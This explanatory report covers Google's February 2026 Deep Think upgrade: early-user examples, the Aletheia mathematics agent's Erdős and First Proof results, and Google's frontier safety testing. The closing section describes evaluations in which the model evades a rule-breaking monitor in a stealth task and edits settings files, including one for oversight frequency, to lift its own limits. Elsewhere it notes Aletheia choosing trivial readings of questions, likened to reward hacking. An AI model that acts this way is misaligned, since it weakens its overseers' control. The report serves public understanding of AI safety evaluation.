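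The best settings are hard to predict. A team at Rice University got its largest molybdenum disulfide crystals at a high temperature and a low flow of gas, according to Rice News, but that result applies only to the conditions the team tested. Compound Semiconductor's *Real-time view reveals 2D semi growth secrets* still describes controlling the growth of these crystals as a major challenge. Trying every combination is impractical because five settings with six possible values each give 7,776 recipes, which would take more than ten years at two furnace runs a day. A model that can suggest a few good recipes from the published literature could save a laboratory a lot of time.

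Google has not disclosed the material or what the laboratory was measuring, and whether 100 μm is impressive depends on both. MIT News reported in 2023 that researchers had covered an 8-inch wafer, about 2,000 times as wide as 100 μm, with a film of molybdenum disulfide. Such a film can consist of many small crystals, so the comparison isn't fair if the Wang Lab wanted a single crystal. For single crystals, Lab Manager quotes Bae, a researcher at Washington University in St. Louis, as saying that other groups were studying a similar material at sizes of tens to hundreds of micrometres. Bae's own team was working at wafer scale.

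A 100 μm crystal would therefore be fairly ordinary for a well-known material but could be a useful advance for a new or difficult one. Google's mention of the "potential discovery of semiconductor materials" suggests that the laboratory was working on something less familiar.

Google credits Deep Think with designing the recipe but doesn't say that the laboratory grew a film with it, though the wording implies it did. A microscope image with a scale bar would show the film's size, and a list of furnace runs would show how reliably the recipe worked. No such measurements appear to have been published, nor a comparison with the earlier recipes. On its later product page, Google DeepMind describes the problem as solved but leaves out the 100 μm figure.

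### Physical components and 3D printing

The third early user, Anupam Pathak, leads research and development in Google's Platforms and Devices division. He previously ran Liftware, a company that made stabilising cutlery for people with hand tremors, so he knows product design well, but he also works for the company selling Deep Think. Google writes only that he tested the mode to speed up the design of physical components. It doesn't identify a component or give the time saved, so this is the least detailed of the three accounts.

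Google also showed Deep Think turning a sketch into a file for 3D printing. The mode analyses the drawing, models the shape and generates the file. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion of the release identified the output as an STL file, a common format that describes an object's surface as a mesh of triangles.

The difficult part is filling in what the sketch leaves out. A drawing from one angle doesn't show the back of an object or how thick its walls are, so the model has to guess. The surface must also close up completely, or the printer's software may be unable to determine which side is solid. An STL file doesn't record units, so if a designer means 40 millimetres and the software interprets the number as inches, the part comes out 25.4 times too large.

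Google didn't report measurements or strength tests for the printed design, so the demonstration is better evidence that Deep Think can design decorative objects than that it can design parts like brackets or hinges, which have to fit other parts and carry a load.

The same Hacker News user had recently launched a design tool that turns text into 3D models, and was much less optimistic about doing this in one step. In the developer's tests, the Gemini 3 models gave the best results for their price but were still "very, VERY far" from producing a complex design at the first attempt. The tool therefore lets people draw arrows on a picture of the 3D model to point out mistakes. The leading AI models failed badly when they tried to correct 3D shapes without human help. The developer doesn't mention testing the upgraded Deep Think, and has a commercial interest in a process that needs such a tool.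 But the developer had run many such tests, and the complaint is about correcting faulty designs, which Google's demonstration doesn't include.

### A speed-up for a chess program

The most specific early example came from outside Google's announcement. On release day, a programmer who posts as anematode wrote on Hacker News that Deep Think had found a "small but nice little optimization" in Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. The comment links to pull request 6613, a proposed change to the project's public code that the maintainers review and accept or reject.

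It's unclear from the comment whether they accepted this one or how much faster it made the program. Anematode was at least well placed to judge it. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260213-0606* (2026), from a site that tests each new version of Stockfish, lists a different change by anematode that the project adopted the next day.

Stockfish chooses moves by searching through many positions, so a faster version can look further ahead in the same time. The gain from a small optimisation can be hard to tell from noise. Stockfish's documentation recommends measuring each version's speed at least 20 times and warns that an apparent gain of 0.3% could be meaningless.

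The project also tests changes by having the new version play the old one. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0458* (2026) reports such a test of another small speed-up, by a different programmer. Over 262,880 games, the faster version won 68,379, lost 67,747 and drew the rest. By the Elo formula, it is about 0.8 rating points stronger, far too little for a human opponent to notice. This check is much stricter than any Google described for its own examples, and it is easy for the project to run because computers play all the games.

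Anematode also compared Deep Think informally with other models. Earlier ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, had mostly suggested changes that made no difference because the compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions, already made them. This suggests that Deep Think was better at telling real improvements from redundant ones, although Anematode didn't say how many of Deep Think's suggestions failed.

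### What selected examples can show

If the flaw in Carbone's example was real, Deep Think can find an error that expert reviewers missed. But one success doesn't show how often the mode works, and a company choosing examples for an announcement has an incentive to leave out failures.

Google hasn't disclosed how many early testers tried Deep Think, so its success stories don't show how often the model succeeds. If each tester tried one problem, three successes could come from 100 testers, a 3% success rate, or from four, a 75% rate. Google has been more open about failures in its mathematics research, including those in an evaluation on 700 open problems, which The Decoder covered in *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*.

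Outsiders' reports have a similar bias, because people who get nothing useful from a model are less likely to post about it. In a proper trial, researchers would choose the tasks and define success before running the model, then report every attempt.

| Use | What to record | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics papers | Real flaws found, flaws missed, false alarms and hours spent checking them | Gemini 3.1 Pro without Deep Think; specialists reading the same papers |
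| Growing crystals | Size and quality of the crystals from every furnace run | Recipes from the laboratory's staff and from standard optimisation software, with the same number of runs |
| Designing parts | Parts that print and fit the first time; corrections needed | An engineer using ordinary design software |
| Speeding up code | Changes suggested, changes accepted and the measured gain | Other models working on the same code |

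The comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro matters for all four uses because the base model accounted for most of the improvement on ARC-AGI-2 and might have been able to find Carbone's flaw or write the crystal recipe at a fraction of the cost.

Each trial would also need enough repetitions. If the Wang Lab's new recipe worked three times out of three, its true success rate could still plausibly be as low as 37%, because a recipe that works 37% of the time succeeds three times in a row about once in 20. Ten successes out of ten would raise that lower limit to 74%.

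## Deep Think in research mathematics and computer science

Google has published Deep Think's failures as well as its successes in mathematics, so readers can estimate how often its answers to research questions are correct. Google devoted one sentence of its February announcement to this work, crediting Deep Think with enabling "specialized agents" to explore research-level mathematics. The main one is Aletheia, which Google DeepMind built on top of Deep Think. In December 2025, Aletheia tried 700 open problems and found new, correct solutions to all or part of four of them. About two-thirds of the answers it offered were wrong.

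Most of the published results predate the February version. Google's researchers used internal versions of Deep Think, often with a lot of computation, so subscribers could not have expected the same results.

### How Aletheia works

Aletheia writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, as people do. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe three subagents, called the Generator, the Verifier and the Reviser, each of which makes its own calls to a Gemini model. They work in a loop:

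1. The Generator writes a candidate solution.
2. The Verifier reads it and looks for mistakes. If it finds none, Aletheia returns the solution.
3. If the solution needs only small repairs, the Reviser makes them and sends the new version back to the Verifier.
4. If the solution has a critical flaw, the Generator starts again.
5. If nothing has passed by the time Aletheia reaches a preset limit on attempts, it returns no solution.

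The Verifier is a separate step because the model often detects mistakes in a finished proof that it missed while writing it. Feng and colleagues suggest this may happen because training rewards guessing, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look well supported. Either way, it helps to show the model the proof without the reasoning that produced it.

AlphaProof writes formal proofs, which a computer checks. Aletheia's Verifier is a language model and can approve a wrong proof, but Aletheia can draw on the whole mathematical literature, very little of which is written in formal languages.

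Aletheia can also search the web, mainly to keep it from inventing references. Without search, a model cited a nonexistent paper as proof of a statement about knots. Internet access alone did not fix this, but extensive training in using search tools greatly reduced the number of made-up titles and authors. The remaining errors were harder to spot. In one answer, the model cited a real 1976 paper by Galambos for a "classical result" that isn't in it. Letting the model run Python code helped only slightly, apparently because it already made few calculation errors.

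### Test scores

Aletheia scored 95.1% on the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench, compared with 65.7% for the version of Deep Think that won gold in July 2025. Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of the 30 problems and scored 98.3% on those.

On FutureMath Basic, Google's internal set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the problems and got more than 82% of its answers right. Its overall score was about 46%, according to a chart published by Luong and Mirrokni, so for every 100 problems it gave roughly 10 wrong answers and left roughly 44 blank. A mathematician who has to check every answer may well prefer this to a model that attempts every problem.

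The same paper includes an example of why experts need to read the proofs. Google gave the January 2026 version of Deep Think the sixth problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which the July version had failed. Using an extreme amount of computation, the model found the correct answer, 2112, and the right construction. But its argument relied on a "known theorem" that probably doesn't exist, and an unofficial assessment gave it only one to three of the seven points. The problem had also been public for six months.

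Feng and colleagues tested how much the loop adds by giving Deep Think, with the same base model, the 13 Erdős problems for which Aletheia had found meaningful answers. Deep Think solved eight, using about twice as much computation per problem as Aletheia. The comparison favours Aletheia because it excludes problems that Aletheia missed but Deep Think might have solved. Still, the gap suggests that the separate checking step helps.

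### How much the results owe to the AI

Feng and colleagues give each result a letter for who did the mathematics and a number from 0 to 4 for how significant it is, regardless of who found it. H means the work was mainly done by people, C means it was a collaboration in which people and the AI were both essential, and A means it was done essentially by the AI alone.

| Significance | H: mainly human | C: collaboration | A: essentially autonomous |
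|---|---|---|---|
| 0: negligible novelty | — | — | Erdős problems 652, 654 and 1040 |
| 1: minor novelty | — | — | Erdős problem 1051 |
| 2: publishable in a research journal | Arithmetic volumes; bounds for decision algorithms | Independent sets; a generalisation of Erdős 1051 | Eigenweights |
| 3: major advance | — | — | — |
| 4: landmark breakthrough | — | — | — |

The strongest evidence of autonomous research is the result rated A2, a general formula for eigenweights. These are constants in a formula from arithmetic geometry, a field that uses geometry to study whole numbers. Feng and two other mathematicians, Yun and Zhang, had calculated some examples but had no general formula. Aletheia derived one for three families of symmetry groups, in response to three separate questions, using methods from algebraic combinatorics that the mathematicians did not know well. Deep Think, using the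 same base model and a similar amount of computation, failed on all three questions.

People still chose the questions and wrote the final paper. Feng, who posed the question, also co-led the Aletheia project and so knew both the mathematics and the system well. Feng and colleagues call such successes rare. The eigenweights paper and two of the others came from a wider test on research problems, and the AI made no progress by itself on most of those problems.

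An independent set is a set of points in a network with no two directly connected. Physicists use such sets to model gas molecules that repel one another. In the work on these sets, Aletheia suggested the overall strategy for a difficult inequality, and Joonkyung Lee and Jaehyeon Seo worked out the proof, a reversal of the usual roles. They sometimes kept only Aletheia's statements and proved them independently.

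Level 2 covers most of what professional mathematicians publish, from minor papers to very influential ones, so an A2 rating doesn't mean that Aletheia works at the level of a typical mathematician. For these papers, Aletheia used a base model that came between the July 2025 and January 2026 versions.

### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Between 2 and 9 December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on all 700 that the site then listed as open, using a base model considerably weaker than the January 2026 one. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports the results of each stage, not just the successes.

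| Stage | Number | Share of problems tried |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | 100% |
| Candidate answers that Aletheia returned | 212 | 30.3% |
| Answers that experts could definitely mark right or wrong | 200 | 28.6% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| Correct and addressing the intended problem | 13 | 1.9% |
| New, as far as the researchers could tell | 4 | 0.6% |

Of the 200 answers that experts could mark, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed, even though the Verifier had approved them. Another 50 were valid proofs that didn't address the intended problem, often because they relied on an interpretation that made the question trivial. About one in 15 answers correctly addressed the intended problem, and about one in 50 contained something new.

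The Verifier was more reliable on FutureMath Basic, where over 82% of the returned answers were right. Part of the reason is probably that when a model rarely finds the right answer, even a fairly accurate checker approves more wrong answers than right ones. The Verifier still saved the researchers a lot of work by reducing the number of answers they had to read from 700 to 212. They did not report whether it also rejected any correct proofs.

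Nine of the 13 meaningful answers were not new. Aletheia found published solutions to five of the problems. For the other four, it produced its own proofs, and the researchers later found existing ones. Problem 397 was almost identical to a question from China's 2012 olympiad team selection test, and an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had answered problem 1089.

The number of new results fell as the researchers learned more, from a high of nine to five in the January paper and four in the February paper, after problem 935 moved to the group with existing solutions. Aletheia fully solved only two of the four, problems 652 and 1051, and answered one part of each of the others. The experts judged that none of the four was enough for a research paper by itself. The best was problem 1051, about infinite sums built from neighbouring terms of a sequence, and people working with Aletheia and Deep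 Think later generalised it into a publishable result.

Searching the literature and working out what Erdős had meant took longer than checking the proofs. Some technical terms had two accepted meanings, and Aletheia had not been given the website's conventions. Aletheia correctly solved problem 75 as published, which was non-trivial, but Erdős's wording did not express what he had intended to ask. A computer-checked proof would not have prevented any of this, because a valid formal proof can still answer the wrong question or repeat a known result.

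The researchers also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without credit. They searched Aletheia's reasoning logs and found no sign that it had copied the four rediscovered proofs directly, but they could not rule out indirect copying.

Feng and colleagues conclude that many of the problems were open because few experts had looked at them, rather than because they were hard. They also criticise the usual evidence that AI accelerates science, which consists of successes and leaves out the time spent checking bad answers. Their own study doesn't report how many hours the experts spent, so it can't show whether Aletheia saved time overall.

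### First Proof

First Proof was a set of ten questions that 11 mathematicians took from their own unpublished research. They released the questions on 5 February 2026 and planned to publish the solutions at the end of 13 February, so no model could have learned the answers from the public literature. Feng, Jung and colleagues emailed Aletheia's solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline (*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, 2026).

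The team ran Aletheia twice, once with the base model of the February version of Deep Think and once with the January base model. They pasted in the questions unchanged and gave no further help. Deep Think then reviewed each answer, rejecting one and revising two, and put the remaining proofs into publishable form. At least two academic mathematicians assessed the answers to each problem, though some of these mathematicians had links to Google.

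| Problem | February base model | January base model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, by five votes to two |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No solution | No solution |

Google's headline result of six out of ten counts a problem as solved if either run solved it. On its own, the run with the February base model solved four, and the run with the January model solved five, including the disputed problem 8. Ten problems are too few for this difference to show that the older model was better.

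The experts counted a proof as correct if a journal could publish it after minor revisions. This standard caused the split over problem 8, which is about smoothing a surface made of flat pieces. None of the seven reviewers found an error, but two thought a key step had too little detail for the proof to count as complete.

The flawed answer to problem 7 looked plausible, but it relied on the claim that if a certain symmetry pairs up all the points of a shape, then the shape's Euler characteristic, a number that describes it, must be even. That holds only under extra conditions, which the proof did not establish. Deep Think's final review had marked the answer as fixable, but the revised version still contained the mistake. The January run solved the problem, which had appeared as an open question in a 2023 book. It needed about ten times as much computation as Aletheia had used on any earlier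 problem.

Across both runs, nine of the 12 answers were correct if problem 8 counts, compared with 63 of 200 in the Erdős study. Both the agent and its base models had improved since December, but the tests also differ. The First Proof organisers had written their questions carefully and already had a proof for each one, while some of the Erdős problems may be far too hard for anyone to solve.

OpenAI did about as well with an unreleased model. InfoQ (2026) reports that the company first claimed six correct solutions, then five after finding a logical flaw in its answer to problem 2. OpenAI's staff had chosen the best outputs from several attempts.

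One First Proof result came from the publicly available version of Deep Think. Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff, who work with Google, used it to solve problem 10 by sampling several answers and combining the best parts. The solution was as efficient as the best one Aletheia had found and took much less computation to find, but it depended on two experts who could recognise the good parts.

### Working techniques in computer science and physics

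*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which researchers worked with Gemini, mostly by exchanging messages with it. Most are in theoretical computer science, with a few in physics, economics and optimisation. Unless otherwise noted, the researchers used an internal, more advanced version of Deep Think with a long series of checking steps added at the end. Luong and Mirrokni count 18 research problems and say that about half of the results are aimed at strong conferences, one of which had already accepted a paper.

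The researchers rarely got a full solution from one question. Several techniques helped:

- Split the problem into small claims and point out specific mistakes, so that the model can repair one step without starting again.
- Ask the model to prove or refute a statement, without hinting at which is expected. Otherwise it tends to argue for whatever the question suggests.
- Have the model list every outside theorem it uses. The researcher then looks up the exact statements and gives them back to the model.
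- Let the model write programs that test its formulas against known numerical values, and return any errors to it automatically. The researchers used this method to calculate the radiation from cosmic strings, which are hypothetical defects in space.
- Remove the source paper if the model refuses to try a problem because the paper calls it an open conjecture. The model will often attempt the same problem when it sees only the definitions and the statement.

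The model was especially useful for finding tools from distant fields. Euiwoong Lee wanted to improve an algorithm for Max-Cut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The classic method guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible result. Lee reduced the problem of improving the algorithm in certain cases to a geometry problem, which the model solved using measure theory, a tool researchers in this area seldom use.

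Lee could not fully verify the first answer, partly because the proof had gaps and partly because the mathematics was unfamiliar. Over several rounds, Lee asked for references, looked them up and fed them back to the model, until it produced a proof that Lee could follow. The proof shows that an improvement exists but gives no formula for its size.

### A conjecture refuted with three items

In another case, the model did nearly everything alone. Morteza Zadimoghaddam and Vahab Mirrokni gave it a 2015 paper and asked it to find and solve an open question from the paper. The model chose a conjecture about assigning items that arrive one at a time, such as advertising slots, to whichever agent values them most.

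Each agent's valuation has diminishing returns, meaning an item never adds more value when the agent already has more items. A "greedy" method gives each item to the agent who gains most from it then. If the items arrive in random order, this method achieves at least 50.52% of the best possible total value. The 2015 paper had shown that the guarantee would rise to 56.7% if its conjecture was true.

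The conjecture compares two changes to the order in which items arrive. In the first, an item stays where it is and a copy of it arrives at the end. In the second, the item itself moves to the end. For each change, the value gained from the last arrival is summed over every choice of item, then averaged over all possible orders. The conjecture was that this average is never greater for copying than for moving.

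The model refuted it with only three items, X, Y and Z, and two agents, who value them as follows:

| Items held | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10.1 | 10 |
| Y | 10.1 | 7 |
| Z | 10.1 | 11 |
| X and Y | 15.2 | 17 |
| X and Z | 20.2 | 16 |
| Y and Z | 20.2 | 16 |
| X, Y and Z | 25.3 | 21 |

Suppose the items arrive in the order X, Y, Z:

1. X is worth 10.1 to agent 1 and 10 to agent 2, so agent 1 gets it.
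2. Y would add 15.2 − 10.1 = 5.1 for agent 1 and 7 for agent 2, so agent 2 gets it.
3. Z would add 20.2 − 10.1 = 10.1 for agent 1 and 16 − 7 = 9 for agent 2, so agent 1 gets it.
4. Now a copy of one item arrives. A second X would add 10 for agent 2, a second Y would add 5.1 for agent 1, and a second Z would add 9 for agent 2. A copy is worth nothing to the agent who already has the item. The total for copying is 24.1.

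The same calculation gives 18.1 for the order Y, X, Z and 20.1 for each of the other four orders. The average for copying is therefore 122.6 / 6 ≈ 20.43, about 0.13 higher than the average of 20.3 for moving. Even this small difference disproves the conjecture, because it was supposed to hold in every case.

The counterexample is unusually strong evidence for an AI result because anyone can check it by hand. It rules out only one way of proving that the greedy method reaches 56.7%, and doesn't show that the method falls short of that figure.

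### An error in a cryptography proof

The second case resembles the flaw that Carbone found with Deep Think, but here the paper, the error and the reviewers are all public. Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev had claimed in a preprint a major result about SNARGs (succinct non-interactive arguments), which are very short proofs that a computation is correct. A phone could use one to check a cloud server's work without repeating it.

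Cryptographers have long wanted to build SNARGs for a very broad class of problems from one standard assumption, that a puzzle called "learning with errors" is hard even for quantum computers. Guan and Yogev claimed to have done this. Woodruff's team gave the preprint to a model that they describe only as internal to Google, so it may not have been Deep Think. Because a simple request to check a proof often produced a shallow review or imaginary errors, they had the model work in stages:

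1. Write a review that lists only errors and improvements.
2. Criticise that review, recheck each derivation and remove any false claims of error.
3. Write a revised review.
4. Criticise the review again, making sure that it covers the whole paper, including the appendices.
5. Write a final version.

The final review found that a construction did not fully satisfy the definition it was meant to meet. The method uses random numbers to compress a long proof into a short digest, called a shadow. The definition requires two proofs that look the same in the part being examined to have identical shadows for every choice of random numbers, but the construction guaranteed this only for nearly every choice.

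That small gap was fatal because an attacker doesn't have to choose at random. They could look for one of the rare bad choices and might then be able to produce a convincing proof of a false statement. The paper's security argument rested on the assumption that no bad choices existed.

Two outside cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, confirmed the error. Guan and Yogev accepted it, added a warning in red to the preprint and helped write the account of how the model had found it. Jain and Jin also noted that the model had raised other, less relevant issues. The account doesn't give a number, so this case doesn't show how often such a reviewer raises false alarms.

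### What the researchers say goes wrong

Woodruff and colleagues present Gemini as a "bright junior collaborator" whose work needs checking, rather than an autonomous researcher. The model makes mistakes with constants and assumptions, and sometimes abandons a promising approach because it needs an advanced theorem. Their paper collects successful collaborations, so it can't provide a success rate like the one in the Erdős study.

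Feng and colleagues are blunter in the Aletheia papers, writing that the agent is still far more error-prone than people, even with its Verifier. When a question is ambiguous, Aletheia tends to choose the easiest interpretation, even if an expert would see at once that it wasn't the intended one. The researchers compare this to reward hacking, in which a model meets the literal requirements of a task but not its purpose.

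They add that its autonomous proofs have been short and elementary compared with human research. They attribute its successes to clever technical manipulation or wide knowledge rather than what mathematicians would call creativity.

### The AI co-mathematician

In May 2026, Google DeepMind described a system for longer projects. In *AI co-mathematician*, Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) argue that much of mathematics consists of choosing questions, reading, running calculations and abandoning ideas, none of which fits well into a single exchange with a chatbot. Their system gives the mathematician a shared workspace and a team of agents that can work for a long time in the background.

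The user talks to a project coordinator, which divides the work into goals and assigns each to another coordinator. Those coordinators call on specialised agents to search the literature, write code or prove statements. Deep Think is one of the models available for proofs. The system uses commercially available models without special training, and Aletheia and AlphaProof were not yet part of it.

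The researchers demonstrate the system on a variant of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can get around both left-hand and right-hand corners in a corridor. The user wanted an upper limit on the shape's area. The coordinator asked which variant to study and waited for the user to approve the goals. One group of agents then looked for methods in earlier papers. A second group designed a computer search, used Deep Think to prove that the search would give a rigorous limit, and had a coding agent write the program. A third group ran the search on many machines at once.

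The results go into a working paper, with margin notes that show the source of each claim and the steps the reviewing agents could not agree on. The system also records failed approaches so that neither the user nor the agents repeat them.

The co-mathematician scored 48% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a record at the time. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had solved 10% in 2025. The increase comes from newer models as well as the new system. A score on fixed problems is also weak evidence of how useful the system is to a mathematician during a long project.

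### AI proofs later in 2026

Google was also working on computer-checked proofs. According to Aarhus University, one of whose mathematicians worked on the project, AlphaProof Nexus solved long-standing open problems by itself in May 2026, and a computer verified every proof. Computer verification rules out the type of error that invalidated most of Aletheia's answers to the Erdős problems, but the system could still misread a question.

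*The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, a 2026 survey of AI-assisted work on open problems, credits Deep Think with another result, disproving a 1981 conjecture in mathematical logic. The survey treats its entries as claims, not as a definitive count of solved problems.

By August 2026, other companies' models had gone well beyond the February results. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in May. In July, Levent Alpöge announced that the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about when one polynomial map can undo another, is false. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists two more advances from August. OpenAI released results on ten open problems, all with computer-checkable proofs. Alpöge and two colleagues, working with Anthropic's Claude, found Hadamard matrices of all 12 sizes below 2,000 for which none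 had been known. These are square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. The 668-row case had been the smallest unsolved one since 2005.

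## How the upgrade was tested for dangerous abilities

Google released the February version of Deep Think without publishing any safety test results. A week later, it published a summary alongside Gemini 3.1 Pro, reporting that Deep Think had not reached any of the ability levels Google treats as critical. The delay started an argument about whether a mode that makes a model think longer needs its own safety tests.

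### Google's testing rules

Google DeepMind tests its strongest models under its Frontier Safety Framework, which it first published in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 companies' policies of this kind. The version in force in February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), covers five areas of risk:

- **CBRN:** helping someone develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
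- **Cyber:** helping with high-impact cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, on a scale that causes severe harm.
- **Machine learning research:** speeding up or automating the development of AI.
- **Misalignment:** being able to evade human control. Google called its approach to this area exploratory and attached no release conditions to it.

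In each area, the framework defines one or more critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. For example, one level for machine learning research is the ability to do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

Google also sets an alert threshold below each critical level. If a model stays below the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. That assumption can fail if ability jumps suddenly, so Google also tests when it detects a large jump.

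Google's framework requires a risk assessment before a new frontier model is first released outside the company. A later version needs another if it has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Google decides whether a version qualifies, and the framework doesn't require the company to publish the assessment's results.

### Tests of the earlier versions

Google tested Gemini 2.5 Deep Think separately from Gemini 2.5 Pro because their abilities differed so much. The August 2025 model card has about 13 pages on severe risks. Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, based mainly on the judgement of eight experts from inside Google and seven from outside. They estimated that it helped with some steps of an attack substantially more than web searches did, though not with all the difficult ones.

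At first, Google DeepMind could not rule out that the mode had reached the critical level. It released the mode with extra safeguards, including filters on dangerous answers, human review of suspicious use and bans for abusive accounts. Before the launch, an internal council reviewed the safety case, a written argument that these measures were enough. By November, further analysis had shown that the mode was below the critical level, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

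Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold, even though it generally did better than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on a set of biology questions. This may be partly because Google changed its definition of the critical level in September 2025. The level used to depend on whether a model helped with scientific procedures in a way that made a mass-casualty attack much easier. It now depends on how much additional harm Google expects in specific scenarios. The lack of an alert in 2026 therefore doesn't mean that the newer models knew less about weapons.

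Safety testers got the December version before subscribers did, as Google had announced in November 2025. Google doesn't appear to have published what the testers found.

### The missing report

Google's announcement of 12 February 2026 included no safety results. Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, publicly asked whether there was a safety report. Calvin argued that skipping one after such a jump in ability "seems nuts", and that companies have little reason to disclose risks if those that disclose nothing escape criticism.

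Google replied and then corrected its reply. The blogger Mowshowitz quotes Calvin's post but only summarises Google's corrected position. According to that summary, Google said the upgrade's greater ability did not strictly require new tests under the framework, but that it had run additional tests anyway and would share the results soon. Mowshowitz was glad that the tests existed but said the delay was unacceptable, as was the claim that the tests were optional.

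Google published the results in the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it released on 19 February. The card describes a full evaluation "following FSF protocols" that focused on Deep Think mode. This is hard to reconcile with the position that the framework required nothing. The card doesn't give the dates of the tests, so it doesn't show whether Google finished them before subscribers got the mode.

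Google had been late with a model card before, when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one. On 2 April it told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but no card had appeared a week later. OpenAI had also released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, weeks before publishing the tool's safety document.

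### What the tests found

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Gemini 3 Pro | Deep Think, February version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Alert threshold reached | Below the alert threshold | Below the alert threshold |
| Hard cyber tasks solved, out of 12 | 4 | 11 | Not published |
| Manipulation, highest odds ratio | Not published | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| RE-Bench, average score | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.27 |
| Situational awareness tasks solved, out of 11 | 3 | 3 | Total not published |
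| Stealth tasks solved, out of 4 | 1 | 1 | Similar to Gemini 3 Pro |

To test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, Google asks its models multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and has experts try to extract help beyond what they could find online. Google DeepMind had described Gemini 3 Pro's information as accurate and "occasionally actionable". It called the February version's information "highly accurate and actionable", but said it still lacked enough new or complete instructions for the critical stages of an attack. The wording suggests the model had become more capable in this area, though the model card gives no scores to show by how much.

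**Cyber.** In these tests, the model has to break into simulated computer systems and find a hidden piece of text. It can run commands and search the web. One set has 12 hard tasks that each test a single skill, such as exploiting a known weakness. A newer set has 13 complete attacks with several stages, and Gemini 3 Pro could not finish any of them. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro, and that both were above the alert threshold but below the critical level. After accounting for the cost of computation, Google found that the model did considerably worse with Deep Think mode than without it. Deep Think mode showed no sign of greater ability even when given a lot of computation.

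The test method may partly explain the result. In the November tests, Google gave a model between 10 and 200 attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt found the flag. Deep Think's ability to explore different solutions and choose among them would therefore add little, because the plain model already had many parallel attempts and any that worked could be identified immediately by the flag.

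Suppose the plain model finds a flag in 2% of its attempts. In 200 attempts, its chance of finding it at least once is

1 − 0.98<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.98

If a Deep Think attempt costs 14 times as much, as it did on ARC-AGI-2, the same money buys only about 14 attempts, and Deep Think would have to succeed in about 25% of them to do equally well.

To test Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation, Google recruited 610 people in the UK and measured their views on a topic before and after the experiment. Some talked with a chatbot that Google had told to change their minds and given manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments. Google also recorded whether people would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

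An odds ratio compares the odds of a change in view between the two groups. If 20% of the flashcard readers changed their views, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. A ratio of 3.6 would then put the chatbot users' odds at 0.9, meaning about 47% of them changed theirs. Deep Think's 3.6 is the highest of several ratios for changes in belief, and it equals Gemini 3 Pro's, so the extra computation apparently did not make the mode more persuasive.

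**Machine learning research.** RE-Bench consists of seven research tasks that each take a skilled person several hours. Google leaves out two that need internet access. Deep Think averaged 1.27 on the other five, where a score of 1 means matching a solution carefully prepared by a human expert. In its best-known result, it cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, while the expert's version took 94.

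The average doesn't mean Deep Think was 27% better than a human researcher. In the November tests, Google gave the model 16 attempts of two hours each and, on most tasks, kept only the best score, so a model can do well even if most of its attempts fail. The tasks are also short and clearly defined, whereas much of a researcher's job is deciding what to try. Google had described Gemini 3 Pro as "substantially below" the alert threshold, but it described Deep Think only as below it. Google did not publish the threshold.

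**Misalignment.** To escape human control, a model would need to understand its own situation and act without anyone noticing. Google tests both abilities. In one stealth task, the model works in customer support and can resolve more requests by breaking the company's rules, but loses points if a separate system catches it.

The situational awareness tasks test whether the model can identify and change the limits it runs under. In "max tokens", a settings file limits how much the model can write at once, but the task requires a longer answer, so the model must notice the limit and edit the file to succeed. Deep Think succeeded almost every time on this task and on two others, "context size mod" and "oversight frequency". No earlier model had solved any of the three consistently.

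This was the clearest new ability in the safety tests. Deep Think still did not pass the alert threshold, because its results on the other tasks were inconsistent and its stealth had not improved. Google's researchers think a model would need stealth at the level of the best humans, along with basic situational awareness, to cause severe harm in this way. Because the tests give the model a goal and a reason to get around its limits, they measure its ability to do so rather than its tendency.

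### What the model card leaves out

The card covers severe risks in about three pages, compared with about 13 for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Most of the numbers an outsider would need to check Google's conclusions are missing, including how many cyber tasks were solved and how much computation Deep Think used.

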